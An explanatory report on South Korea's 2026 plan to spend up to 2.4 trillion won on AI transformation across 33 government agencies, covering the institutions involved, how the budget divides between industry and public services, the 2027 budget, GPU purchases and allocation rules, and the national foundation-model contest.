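# South Korea's 2026 plan to spend 2.4 trillion won on AI transformation across 33 government agencies

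## What did South Korea announce in January 2026?

On 28 January 2026 South Korea's government announced that 33 ministries, agencies and commissions would spend up to 2.4 trillion won (about $1.67 billion) that year on projects to bring artificial intelligence into fields from defence to agriculture. Korean officials call this work AX, short for AI transformation. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) presented the plan at a meeting of ministers concerned with science and technology, along with a scheme to help the other ministries carry out their projects.

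The science ministry said the 2.4 trillion won was about five times the 2025 figure of 500 billion won, according to *South Korea to set up one-stop support hub* (2026), a summary of the ministry's statement by the regulatory news service MLex. The rounded figures give a factor of 4.8. The budget proposal that the cabinet approved in August 2025 included 2.6 trillion won for AI transformation, The Asia Business Daily reported, which is slightly more than five times the 2025 amount. In March 2026, Lee Jin-soo, a director general at the science ministry, still described the increase as more than fivefold, according to the technology news site DigitalToday.

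The 33 agencies receive the budgets but pass much of the money on. The largest single item, at about a quarter of the total, is 613.5 billion won for AX Sprint, a programme that gives companies grants and loans to bring AI products to market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Invests 754 Billion Won in AI Commercialization... 'AX-Sprint' Fully Launched*. English-language coverage nevertheless presented the money as government spending on itself, as in The Korea Times' *Gov't to spend $1.67 bil. on AI transformation in public sector* (2026).

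The 2.4 trillion won is about a quarter of the government's 2026 AI budget, which The Financial News' *Government Launches Cross-Ministerial AX Council* (2026) puts at 9.9 trillion won. Most of the rest goes to computing, research and training. Spending on AI transformation is about a third of one percent of the 727.9 trillion won national budget.

### AX, GPUs and foundation models

AX means bringing AI into the work of an industry, an agency or a service. For example, Korean labour inspectors who handle a complaint have to read statements from both the employer and the employee. An AI system now summarises and analyses those statements so that inspectors can find the points in dispute faster. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, describes the system in *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, a chapter in a review of Korea's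 digital government.

An agency that wants something similar needs a model, chips to run it on, data from its own field and people who know how to put these together. The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model consists largely of such calculations. The model is usually a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as summarising statements or answering questions about regulations. Since August 2025, the Korean government has also been giving domestic developers GPUs, data and staff to build foundation models, so that the country does not have to depend on foreign ones.

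Officials use the term AX loosely, which makes the budget figures easy to confuse. The science ministry labels 5.1 trillion won of its own 2026 budget "AI transformation", including spending on computing infrastructure and basic AI technology, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's survey of Korean science policy, *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026). The survey also puts the government's AI research and development budget at exactly 2.4 trillion won, but that budget roughly doubled from 2025, so it cannot be the one that rose fivefold.

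### The meeting of 28 January

The ministers discussed a draft of the one-stop support plan, under which the government would give ministries advice, computing, models and data at every stage of an AI project. The science ministry had already included a one-stop AX support system in the 2026 work plan it presented to the president in December. DigitalToday reported that the ministers also discussed an investment strategy for national research from 2026 to 2030, new licences that let anyone train AI on publicly owned works, a second package of information security measures, and a draft of "K-Moonshot", a programme to solve large scientific problems with AI.

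The chair was Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister. Bae had left CES, the technology fair in Las Vegas, with the impression that AI was spreading quickly into robotics, manufacturing and logistics, and pointed to China's progress with AI in machines. Bae said Korea would have to "respond with far greater speed than we do now", in the Financial News' translation.

### Who decides what

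South Korea's ministries have long built their own information systems. Some of these are excellent, but they often could not work together, as the OECD explains in another chapter of its review, *Strengthening governance, investment, and skills for digital government*. Spending on AI through 33 separate bodies could easily create the same problem. Most of the institutions that now share responsibility for AX are new or have new powers, and their main task is coordination.

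The National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by President Lee Jae-myung, is at the top. It decides the main direction of AI policy and coordinates between ministries. The Japan Science and Technology Agency assessed that the previous government's AI committee mostly gave advice and had little control over the ministries.

Each ministry also has a chief AI officer of vice-minister rank. These officers meet in a council under the president's senior secretary for AI and future planning. In March 2026 that secretary was Ha Jung-woo, who came from the cloud company of Naver, Korea's largest search engine. Through the council, the president's office can deal directly with one responsible person in every ministry.

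The science ministry, led by Bae, a former head of LG's AI research institute, runs AI policy day to day. A government reorganisation in October 2025 made its minister a deputy prime minister, a rank the post had not carried for 17 years. Bae therefore outranks the other ministers whose projects the science ministry is supposed to coordinate, except the finance minister, who is the other deputy prime minister.

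Bae coordinates through the science ministers' meeting, which settles science and AI questions that need agreement between ministries. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok chaired the first one on 24 November 2025, and MLex reported at the time that the science minister would chair later meetings. Its 21 members include the ministers of finance, defence, the interior, health, industry and the budget, the chair of the privacy regulator, and the vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee. The agriculture minister is not on the membership lists printed by the Financial News and the Japanese agency, although the January announcement covers agriculture.

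The Ministry of the Interior and Safety (the interior ministry) is responsible for digital government under the Electronic Government Act. It writes the policy on how central ministries and local governments use AI, and it leads the rollout of the common AI platform, the shared system through which officials use AI models on the government's internal network. Its responsibilities overlap somewhat with the science ministry's. In the government's list of 123 national policy tasks, the science ministry received numbers 20 to 23, including one to make Korea the country that uses AI best, while the interior ministry received number 24, to build the world's best "AI democratic government" (Kim Don-jeong, 2026, *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*). An AI project inside a government office fits both ministries' tasks, so each has set up its own support centre for the one-stop plan.

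The Ministry of Planning and Budget, or budget ministry, is the youngest of the three. The October reorganisation took the budget office out of the finance ministry and put it under the prime minister. The budget ministry prepares the national budget and oversees AX Sprint, the largest AX programme, although the science ministry leads AX as a whole. In AX Sprint, eleven ministries look for needs in their own fields that an AI product could meet, and the budget ministry coordinates them, according to *정부, AI 상용화 프로젝트 229개 선정…7540억원 투입* (Park Doo-ho, 2026).

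### The aim and the AI Action Plan

The government's stated aim is for Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, which in practice means third place, after the United States and China. According to the OECD, the previous president's administration had adopted this aim in a 2024 strategy, along with a target that 95% of the public sector and 70% of industry should be using AI by 2030. President Lee, who took office in June 2025, kept the goal and made AI the first national priority. The goal appeared again in June 2026 in the government's new five-year plan for science and technology, which sets out more than 200 trillion won of research spending (Lee In-hee, 2026, *AI 3대 강국 도약 목표…5년간 R&D 200조 투자*).

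The AI Action Plan for 2026–2028 sets out what the ministries are supposed to do. The National AI Strategy Committee published it as *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), a month after the January meeting. The committee began work on the plan in September 2025, held about a hundred meetings in three months, and explained the draft to 330 organisations at the end of December. The final version has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations in 12 fields. Five fields cover what is needed to make AI: computing and data infrastructure, next-generation technology, skilled people, models and regulation. Another five cover its use in industry, public services, the regions, culture and defence. The last two are international cooperation and a "basic AI society", which would use AI to secure welfare, education and work for everyone.

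Nearly every recommendation has a responsible ministry and a deadline. The science ministry is responsible for 121 of the 326, followed by education with 32, industry with 31, the interior ministry with 25 and defence with 23. The committee wanted 81 of them done by the end of March 2026 and another 185 by the end of the year, so more than four fifths were due in the same year as the 2.4 trillion won spending plan.

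For public services, the committee wants officials to use AI in their own work, partly to reduce barriers between departments. It also wants a single AI-based platform where citizens can submit applications and complaints. In defence, the committee is mainly concerned with speed. It estimates that AI technology advances every three to six months, but the military normally takes ten years or more to acquire weapons, so the committee recommends a much faster procedure for AI.

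Many of the recommendations are for a ministry to produce a plan, and the January announcement relies on some of these plans already being in place. For example, the government offered ministries access to its advanced GPUs in January. But under the Action Plan, the science ministry had until the second quarter of 2026 to survey how many GPUs the country has, and until the fourth quarter to plan how to distribute the government's own. A ministry requesting GPUs in the spring would have done so before a general allocation plan was due. The target for the government's stock is at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028.

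The division of powers was also unfinished. The committee complained that responsibility for data, which every AI project needs, was split among several laws and four boards, and that this confused the people who had to apply the rules. On 10 February 2026 the cabinet named a chief data officer for the country, the head of the national statistics office, which had recently been upgraded to something like a data ministry. The committee also wanted a national chief technology officer. It set a mid-year deadline for deciding how these officers and the chief AI officers should work together, with bills to follow in the National Assembly by the end of the year.

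The government met some of its early deadlines. K-Moonshot, which ministers had seen in draft in January, was due by the end of March, and the science ministry's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026) is dated 25 February. In it, the ministry pledges to solve 12 national research problems with AI by 2035 and to double Korea's share of the world's most cited scientific papers, from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2% in 2030.

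### The digital platform government

A forerunner of AX was the "digital platform government" of Lee's predecessor, President Yoon Suk-yeol. Like AX, it covered the whole government and had a presidential committee in charge. It aimed to connect the ministries' separate systems so that citizens and companies could get services in one place.

In September 2023 the committee requested a budget of 926.2 billion won for 2024, 121% more than the year before, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Government Shows Commitment to Digital Transformation*. Twenty ministries had asked for a total of 1.4 trillion won. The largest item in the committee's request was 75.8 billion won to move government systems to the cloud, which is shared computing that agencies use over a network. Another 20.5 billion won was for identity cards on mobile phones. The request also included 11 billion won, little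 more than 1% of the total, for services built on large AI models, the kind of project that AX is about. The committee hoped this money would help government bodies develop 100 such services with models from private companies.

The two totals are not really comparable, because the earlier one paid mostly for ordinary information technology and the later one includes large sums for companies, but what the government wants to buy has clearly changed. Korean governments tend to rename their digital programmes when they take office, and the OECD warns that each new set of priorities has to be weighed against long-term strategy. Some of the work continues under the new names, such as the common AI platform, which was already part of the 2024 strategy and which the interior ministry carried over into AX.

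## What does the 2.4 trillion won cover?

The science ministry announced the 2.4 trillion won as a single sum. DigitalToday's report of the January meeting does not list the 33 agencies or their shares, and a full breakdown does not appear to be public. The closest substitute is the August 2025 budget proposal, in which the government divided an earlier version of the sum by purpose. Less than a tenth of that earlier sum was for public services, and more than half was probably for industry.

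The web portal AX360 also lists the ministries' AX projects with their budgets and eligible recipients, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AX 원스톱 지원 포털 『AX360°』 서비스 개시* (2026). The science ministry has run the portal with Korea's AI and software industry association since 4 August 2026. It helps companies and researchers find projects to apply for, so its entries may not add up to 2.4 trillion won.

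### How the government divided the sum

The proposal divided its 2.6 trillion won for AX between industry, daily life and public services. The Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI* puts AX Sprint, the main item for daily life, at 900 billion won and public services at 200 billion. If AX Sprint made up all the daily-life spending, about 1.5 trillion won was left for industry.

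The 200 billion won for public services was about 8% of the proposed total. Half of it was for a new "public AX" programme. Under the programme, 40 projects chosen through open calls would get 3 billion won each over two years, and five larger ones would get 10 billion each. Another 35.5 billion was for personalised welfare services, and 23.9 billion was for AI in police patrols and disaster response.

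The industry part is harder to pin down. The Asia Business Daily lists 551 billion won for technology such as AI models for humanoid robots, 600 billion for a test area for self-driving vehicles, 613.5 billion for autonomous ships and 997.3 billion for AI chips that work inside devices. These four items alone come to about 2.8 trillion won, more than the entire AX sum, so at least some of them must be totals for several years. Kim Don-jeong's overview of government AI programmes gives the ship project a term from 2026 to 2032. (The 613.5 billion won for ships has nothing to do with the 613.5 billion that AX Sprint eventually received.)

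By the time the National Assembly passed the 2026 budget in December 2025, the AX sum had fallen to 2.4 trillion won and the total for AI had fallen from 10.1 to 9.9 trillion. President Lee had told the Assembly in November that the 10.1 trillion consisted of 2.6 trillion for introducing AI and 7.5 trillion for talent and infrastructure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025). Adding the same 7.5 trillion to the final AX sum gives 9.9 trillion, so the 2.4 trillion is almost certainly part of the total AI budget, and the cut seems to have come from AX.

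A cut to AX Sprint probably accounts for most or all of the drop of about 200 billion won in the AX total. AX Sprint's budget fell by 286.5 billion won, from 900 billion in the proposal to 613.5 billion. With figures this rounded, the two reductions could be the same one, provided that the 900 billion was for 2026 alone.

Many sources still give 10.1 trillion won for the 2026 AI budget because they never updated the figure from the proposal, which was for 10.1398 trillion. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *South Korea Uses Artificial Intelligence as a Key Tool for Economic Transformation* also places the whole 10.1 trillion inside the science ministry's budget of 23.7 trillion, although the science ministry has only about half of the AI money.

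### Is it public-sector spending?

All of the money is public, but much of it does not pay for AI in the public sector. The Korea Times and MLex both used "public sector" in their headlines. The confusion may come from the Korean plan's term "government AX projects", which can mean projects to change how the government works or projects that the government pays for.

The clearest counterexample is AX Sprint, which accounts for 613.5 billion of the 2.4 trillion won (25.6%), according to *New Tech 트렌드* (2026), a newsletter of the Korea Insurance Development Institute. Companies receive 473.5 billion won of this as grants and subsidies and 140 billion won as loans. The products they develop with the money are meant for the market, though the government may also buy some of them.

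The science, industry and small-business ministries also issued a joint call for companies' AX projects in March 2026, worth 432 billion won according to the Financial News' *Lee Calls 432 Billion-Won AX Integration Notice* (2026). President Lee praised it as proof that the walls between ministries had come down. The three ministries had previously advertised their programmes separately, so companies had to check each one, Lee Jin-ho reported for DigitalToday. If this money is part of the 2.4 trillion won and does not overlap with AX Sprint, the two programmes together make up about 44% of the total.

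The proposal allocated 200 billion won to public services, a little over 8% of the final total if parliament left that sum unchanged. Roughly half of the 2.4 trillion won would then remain, and the published figures do not show who gets it. Some surely goes to research institutes and universities, and some to the armed forces, since the January announcement listed defence among the fields.

Companies also do much of the work on the state's own systems. The science ministry held an open competition to choose domestic AI companies for ten projects meant to make everyday life easier, according to Kim Don-jeong. Public AX projects starting in 2026 include a tax adviser for small taxpayers, an assistant for licence applications and a platform against phone fraud. The Asia Business Daily reports that this group will receive 13 billion won over two years, a tiny share of the AX budget. This money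 pays companies to provide public services, whereas AX Sprint grants fund products that the companies can sell.

### The size of the sum

The Korea Times converted the 2.4 trillion won to $1.67 billion and MLex converted it to $1.68 billion, which imply exchange rates of about 1,437 and 1,429 won to the dollar. If the budget rose exactly fivefold from 2025, the 2025 budget was 0.48 trillion won.

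An even split would give each of the 33 agencies about 73 billion won (some $51 million). Without AX Sprint, which about ten ministries share, the average falls to 54 billion won. Neither average is a good guide to what a typical agency will get, because a few ministries are likely to receive most of the money, as they do in the wider AI budget. The 2.4 trillion won is also a maximum, given as "up to" in the English announcement, so actual spending may be lower.

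### New money or new labels?

Two new programmes account for a little more than a third of the fivefold rise, an increase of 1.9 trillion won. AX Sprint, which did not exist in 2025, makes up about a third of the increase, and the public AX programme adds 100 billion won in the proposal.

There are two reasons for caution about the rest. The first is that the 2025 starting point may be too low. Supplementary budgets raised Korea's AI total that year from about 3.3 trillion won in the main budget to about 5.7 trillion. The 0.5 trillion won for AX appears to come from the main budget, since The Asia Business Daily gives 2.7 trillion for the rest of AI in 2025, and the two sums add up to 3.2 trillion, close to the main budget's total. If any of the supplementary money went to AX, the real increase was less than fivefold. The claim that the AI budget tripled also relies on the main budget for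 2025. Measured against the final 2025 figure, the AI budget grew by about three quarters.

The other reason is that ministries have some freedom to decide what counts as AI. Kim Don-jeong's list of the industry ministry's AI programmes for 2026 includes several marked "continuing", among them research on machinery, with 68 projects at 5 billion won each, and on robots, with 31. Both are older programmes that now have a strong AI component. The machinery programme, for example, develops AI for particular branches of manufacturing. Counting such programmes as AI spending makes the total grow faster than the amount of new work. Kim's list covers the AI budget as a whole, so it does not prove that the same happened within the 2.4 trillion won, but it probably happened there to some extent, given how loosely officials use the term AX.

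A project's label can also affect whether it is reviewed before it is funded. Large projects in Korea normally have to pass a preliminary feasibility study first. The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses the budget for parliament, found that some AI projects were exempt because the budget system classed them as telecommunications, although they were closer to industry or agriculture. One of its officials warned that large projects could go ahead without a feasibility review, The Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025. The office wanted these projects to go through the normal study.

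### The 9.9 trillion won AI budget

The National AI Strategy Committee published an overview of the full AI budget on 5 March 2026. It covers 741 projects at 41 government bodies, eight more than share the AX money. DigitalToday gives the shares of the three largest ministries:

| Ministry | Trillion won | Share of AI budget |
|---|---|---|
| Science and ICT | 5.1 | 51% |
| Trade, industry and energy | 1.7 | 17% |
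| SMEs and startups | 0.9 | 9% |
| The other 38 bodies | about 2.2 | about 23% |

The other 38 bodies average about 58 billion won each. These shares do not apply to the 2.4 trillion won, because the science ministry's share includes most of the computing spending, which belongs to the 7.5 trillion won for talent and infrastructure.

Computing is by far the largest item. The science ministry has 2.1 trillion won for it, about a fifth of the whole AI budget and two fifths of the ministry's share of it. The proposal was to buy 15,000 GPUs with this money, bringing the government's stock to 35,000 ahead of schedule. That works out to about 139 million won per GPU. The money goes to hardware sellers, and the companies and researchers given access to the GPUs benefit from the purchase.

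Other parts of the AI budget go to companies more directly. The small-business ministry is putting 300 billion won into a fund for startups in AI and other advanced technology, and the Financial Services Commission is investing 200 billion won in AI companies through the National Growth Fund. Both are investments, so the state may get some of its money back. Another 20 billion won goes to a programme for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Companies that take part have to pay half the cost themselves.

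### Software companies' complaint

Software companies welcomed the record budget but complained that too much of it was going to hardware. Of the science ministry's 192 AI projects, 42 are for infrastructure and hardware and 31 for software and models. The software projects total 638.3 billion won, less than a third of the 2.1 trillion won for computing.

An industry official told DigitalToday in March that engineers depended on less visible work, such as preparing data, improving algorithms and keeping AI systems running. The official feared that support for programming tools and open-source software would fall short. Small teams might also give up on applying, because of the paperwork and because the programmes were built around large companies.

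The complaint grew stronger when the government published its plans for 2027. Kim Ji-seon (2026), in the Electronic Times column *인공지능 예산 유감*, blamed the budget ministry for shrinking existing programmes for data, cloud services and packaged software while the AI budget grew. Kim thought a few large companies were getting most of the benefit, and proposed many more AI vouchers, which small companies and researchers can use to pay for AI services. In December, Chae Hyo-geun, vice chair of the Korea IT Service Industry Association, saw little change for software companies since the September proposal and worried about a growing belief that software matters less now that AI can write code. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) collected these and other reactions.

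The gap between 638.3 billion and 2.1 trillion won overstates the problem somewhat. The other 119 science ministry projects fall into neither category, and some may well pay for software. AX Sprint and the vouchers are also open to software companies, and developers who get GPUs cheaply from the government benefit from the infrastructure budget too. How much software companies benefit therefore depends partly on who gets the GPUs. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wanted the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early and to reserve some GPUs for small companies and university laboratories.

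Ko also thought the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies, because a contract would give a startup the track record it needs to find other customers. When the government builds its own chatbots, it competes with these companies. On this view, spending a larger share of the money on public services would help the software industry, provided agencies bought existing products.

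None of these articles includes a reply from the government, but Gu Hyuk-chae, first vice minister of science, did answer a related complaint that AI was crowding out basic science. According to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government*, he said that the budget also supported fields such as nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology, and that funding for basic research had risen to about 3 trillion won, though he acknowledged that the increase was small.

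### The budget for 2027

On 1 September 2026 the cabinet approved a 2027 budget proposal of 820.9 trillion won, 12.8% more than in 2026. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle* (Jun Ji-hye, 2026) reported that higher tax revenue from the semiconductor boom made this possible, and that the government even expected its deficit to shrink to 0.1% of GDP. The National Assembly passed a budget of about 825 trillion won on 2 December.

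The science ministry's AI budget rises to 9.4 trillion won, 84.3% more than in 2026. Parliament left that figure unchanged. It is easy to confuse with the 9.9 trillion won that the whole government had for AI in 2026, especially as the ministry calls its own sum the budget for the "great AI transformation". Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* that the 9.4 trillion won was 57% of all government AI spending in the proposal, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won, two thirds more than in 2026.

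The ministry has set aside 5.6 trillion won, more than half of its sum, for advanced models and technology. Another 1.9 trillion is for AI services and their use, and 1.2 trillion is for an "inclusive AI society", which includes university programmes. The remaining 0.8 trillion is for three "megaprojects" in AI data centres, AI chips and physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots.

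The largest new project is to build a Korean frontier model that can compete with the world's most capable models. The government already supports domestic foundation models through a contest that eliminates companies in stages. Critics said the contest was slow and spread GPUs over too many companies at the start. The ministry is considering linking the contest to the new project after its next evaluation, in early 2027.

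The proposal gave the project 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs in the class of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin, 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality training data, and 25 billion won for researchers. The total is 4.675 trillion won, which is probably why some reports say 4.6 trillion and others 4.7 trillion. The ministry wanted to manage the money through an independent fund but had not settled the details by 8 September, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

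The new budget does little to address the software companies' complaint. The GPUs for the frontier model alone take up 41% of the ministry's AI money, the same share that computing had in 2026. Each GPU costs 385 million won, almost three times as much as those in the previous year's plan, though the newer chips are more powerful.

The table below lists the main totals in trillions of won. *과기정통부 역대 최대 규모 2027년 예산안 발표* (Kim Ju-eun, 2026) gives the science ministry's overall budget for all three years, and *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (Jung Jong-oh, 2026) gives the final research budget, which includes 4 trillion won for AI. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

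| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, proposed | 2027, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All government spending | 673.3 | 727.9 | 820.9 | about 825 |
| Research and development | 29.6 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Science ministry, everything | 21.0 | 23.8 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| AI, all ministries | 3.3, later 5.7 | 9.9 | about 16.5 (implied) | not given |
| AI, science ministry | not given | 5.1 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| AX, all ministries | 0.5 | 2.4 | not given | not given |

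The AX row stops in 2026 because coverage of the 2027 budget gives no new total to compare with the 2.4 trillion won. Jun reports 2.6 trillion won for physical AI demonstration projects, the same figure as the AX proposal of 2025, but physical AI is only one part of AX. In March, the government planned to pay 140.5 billion won in 2027 to finish the AX Sprint projects that began in 2026.

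## How does the government help a ministry carry out an AI project?

The one-stop support plan helps with planning an AI project, carrying it out and spreading the results. Ministries are the main users, though MLex also mentions other public organisations. Most of the help is in kind. The science ministry's computing budget pays for GPUs, for example, so a project can cost the state a good deal more than its share of the 2.4 trillion won.

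### Planning a project

At the planning stage, the government selects "national projects" and gives them priority for its GPUs. In early 2026, 28 ministries and agencies applied with 121 projects. Experts and a review committee screened the applications, and a coordinating committee examined them using expert interviews. At the end of March, the science ministers' meeting approved 52 projects from 25 ministries. The criteria were a project's strategic importance, its likely effect on technology and society, and whether the state needed to lead it, according to Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026). The approved projects share 2,832 GPUs, a little over a quarter of what the state had available.

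The science ministry was in an awkward position because it entered its own projects and its minister chairs the meeting that made the final decision. But nearly every ministry that applied got something.

Shin & Kim describe seven of the projects. An eighth, for small manufacturers, appears in the OECD's *GPU provision measures under the National AI Project* (2026). All eight use Nvidia's B200 chip.

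| Project | Ministry or agency | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| A general model for self-driving cars | Industry | 304 |
| Foundation models for particular industries, such as robotics | Science | 256 |
| AI models and products from startups | SMEs and startups | 200 |
| A weather and climate model | Meteorological Administration | 128 |
| Medical AI that summarises consultations and helps read scans | Health | 80 |
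| AI for producing films, games and other content | Culture | 64 |
| Ice and weather forecasts for Arctic shipping | Oceans | 64 |
| Production and quality control in small factories | SMEs and startups | 64 |

These eight have 41% of the GPUs, and the other 44 projects average about 38 each. Most of the eight are for industry. The weather model is the clearest case of an agency improving its own work. The small-business ministry passes all 264 of its GPUs on to companies, which use them for free through NHN Cloud, a Korean cloud provider. The government's help to a ministry therefore often goes to the companies that the ministry supports.

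Ministries can ask an AX advisory group, made up of specialist AI agencies and experts in particular fields, for advice on their plans. Asking is voluntary, which is a weakness because a ministry that does not realise its plan is poor is unlikely to ask. The government approved the national projects only two months after presenting the draft plan on 28 January, so ministries probably wrote most of the 121 applications without the group's advice.

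The government also promised AX guidelines. DigitalToday reported that they would contain success cases, points to watch and information on each field, and The Financial News adds that they would list the main domestic companies and products. The list could save an inexperienced ministry a lot of searching, but it would need frequent updates. It would also steer ministries towards Korean suppliers, which is partly intentional because the government wants its projects to create a market for domestic AI.

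A ministry then has to turn its plan into an order that companies can bid for. In April, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs many of the science ministry's support programmes, started a programme that gives technical help with ordering software and AI, according to DigitalToday's *Office for Government Policy Coordination NIPA sign strategic partnership for AI transition*. Procurement has still often caused delays.

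### Carrying it out

The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety is developing an AI system for inspecting imported food, so that its inspectors can catch more products that break Korean standards. The project, which the science ministry selected in an open call in 2025, has a budget of 2.55 billion won and runs from December 2025 to December 2026. Two companies, Infovalley Korea and ATOZ, are building the system, and the two ministries demonstrated its main functions in May, according to Shin & Kim's *공공 인공지능 전환(AX) 본격화* (2026). The money goes to the companies, and the food ministry gets the system they build. The project is one of 28 such projects that the science ministry runs with the ministries that need them.

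The food project began before the one-stop plan existed. Under the plan, a ministry with a similar project can ask for GPUs, AI models, specialists and legal advice as it works, and for more GPUs if the first allocation is too small.

The legal advice covers the AI Basic Act and the Personal Information Protection Act. On 30 July the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, also published guidelines on practical privacy measures for public AX projects (PIPC, 2026). The guidelines will be more useful to later projects than to those that started in April, which had to make many of their data decisions without them.

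Specialists are probably the hardest resource to supply. In July the science ministry set up a unit to build public AI services with its own developers. It advertised 26 specialist posts and accepted 11 applicants, but four withdrew, Seo Hyo-bin reported in November. The salary limit for 23 of the posts was below 100 million won (about $70,000). Korean AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned 107 million won on average in early 2025, and some at large companies earn about twice that. The unit is separate from the one-stop plan, but any ministry hiring its own AI staff is competing for the same people while offering similar pay.

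### The state's GPUs

The science ministry pays cloud companies to buy and run GPUs. The companies make most of them available for government use and keep the rest for their own business. NHN Cloud, Naver Cloud and Kakao did this with the 2025 budget, according to the OECD. In June 2026 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for a second purchase with a budget of about 2 trillion won (Choi Ho, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*).

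The table shows both purchases, with the oldest type of Nvidia chip first. The operators' share for 2026 is the number ordered minus the number for government use.

| Type | Budget year | For government use | For the operators | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2025 | 2,296 | 760 | already running |
| B200 | 2025 | 8,160 | 1,920 | already running |
| B300 | 2026 | 4,360 | 3,328 | 2027 |
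| Vera Rubin | 2026 | 2,016 | 0 | 2027 |
| Total | | 16,832 | 6,008 | |

None of the GPUs in the 2026 purchase will reach users before 2027, so all the national projects that started in 2026 rely on chips from 2025.

The second purchase was also smaller than planned. The government had wanted 15,000 GPUs at about 139 million won each but ordered 9,704 at roughly 206 million won each. Memory and storage had become more expensive, but the new chips are faster, and the ministry expects them to perform like about 19,000 B200s, according to DigitalToday. The two purchases total 22,840 GPUs, so either the government fell short of the 35,000 in its budget proposal or that figure includes GPUs from other programmes.

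More capacity may come from the National AI Computing Center, a joint project with private operators that broke ground on 3 August in Haenam, in the far southwest. The target is 15,000 GPUs by 2028, but the operators had not yet chosen the chips when Money Today (2026) reported on the project. The government also plans to run some of the officials' AI tools on Korean NPUs (neural processing units, chips designed for AI) and compare the chips' speed and cost with those of GPUs, according to Han Jung-ho (2026) in *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*.

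#### Who gets them and what they pay

NIPA divides the GPUs among three groups: developers of homegrown foundation models, the ministries' national projects, and companies, universities and research institutes that apply for themselves. The last group could first apply in December 2025, when the science ministry offered 2,296 H200s and 2,040 B200s. Universities and research institutes would pay nothing and companies would pay 5–10% of the market price, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*.

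In August, a science ministry official said that renting enough GPUs for one foundation model team at market prices would cost about 40 billion won for six months. If that covers 1,000 GPUs, as seems likely, one GPU costs about 6.7 million won a month, and a company with the discount pays about 330,000 to 670,000 won. At the full price, a year's use of the 2,832 GPUs for national projects would be worth about 227 billion won, nearly a tenth of the AX budget.

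The ministry began giving the national projects their GPUs in April, as each project started. If a project starts late, companies and researchers can apply through an online portal to borrow its GPUs for a short time. The ministry checks usage every month and can take GPUs back from projects that fall behind their plans or use them for something else, DigitalToday reported.

These checks matter because a project may receive a GPU before it is ready to use it. In the government's separate support programme for high-performance computing, about 70% of the GPUs were running below half capacity, according to Nam Hyuk-woo and Han Jung-ho (2026) in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*. Some idle time is normal, since researchers have to prepare data and examine results between training runs, but this much is hard to defend when other applicants are waiting.

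In November NIPA presented stricter rules for 2027, which Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) described in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*. NIPA wants to favour applicants whose data and technical staff are ready, so that training can begin at once. Users who use 20% or less of their GPU capacity for the first two months will have to submit an improvement plan. If usage stays low, they will have to explain why, and NIPA may give the GPUs to someone else.

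The 20% limit is lenient, since a project could leave its GPUs idle three quarters of the time and still pass. The preference for applicants who are ready will probably matter more. It fits poorly with the rest of the one-stop plan, because ministries with messy data and no AI staff need the most help but would be the last to get GPUs. It could still work if the advisory group and the support centres get these ministries ready before they apply.

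### Homegrown foundation models

The government also offers ministries technical advice on using Korean foundation models from the contest that the science ministry started in 2025. Three teams remain in the contest: LG AI Research, the telecoms company SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. A fourth, Motif Technologies, dropped out after the second evaluation in August 2026.

Of the evaluation's 100 points, 40 were for standard tests, 35 for experts' judgements and 25 for users' judgements, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. The four teams averaged 22.5 points on the standard tests, with four points between first and last, and none got more than 30. Motif did well on technology but less well on how easy to use and how useful its model was. A panel of 185 members of the public also voted, but their votes did not affect which teams went through.

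Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the known tests, which would make the scores a poor guide to real use. The ministry asked the testing firm Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation. However, it was checking results on its own index, which supplied 25 of the 40 test points.

These results give a ministry little help in choosing between the three models. A different team led in each part of the evaluation, and the science ministry did not publish which team led which part because the differences were so small. If a ministry builds a service on one of the models now, that model's developer might leave the contest and lose its free GPUs after the next evaluation, in early 2027.

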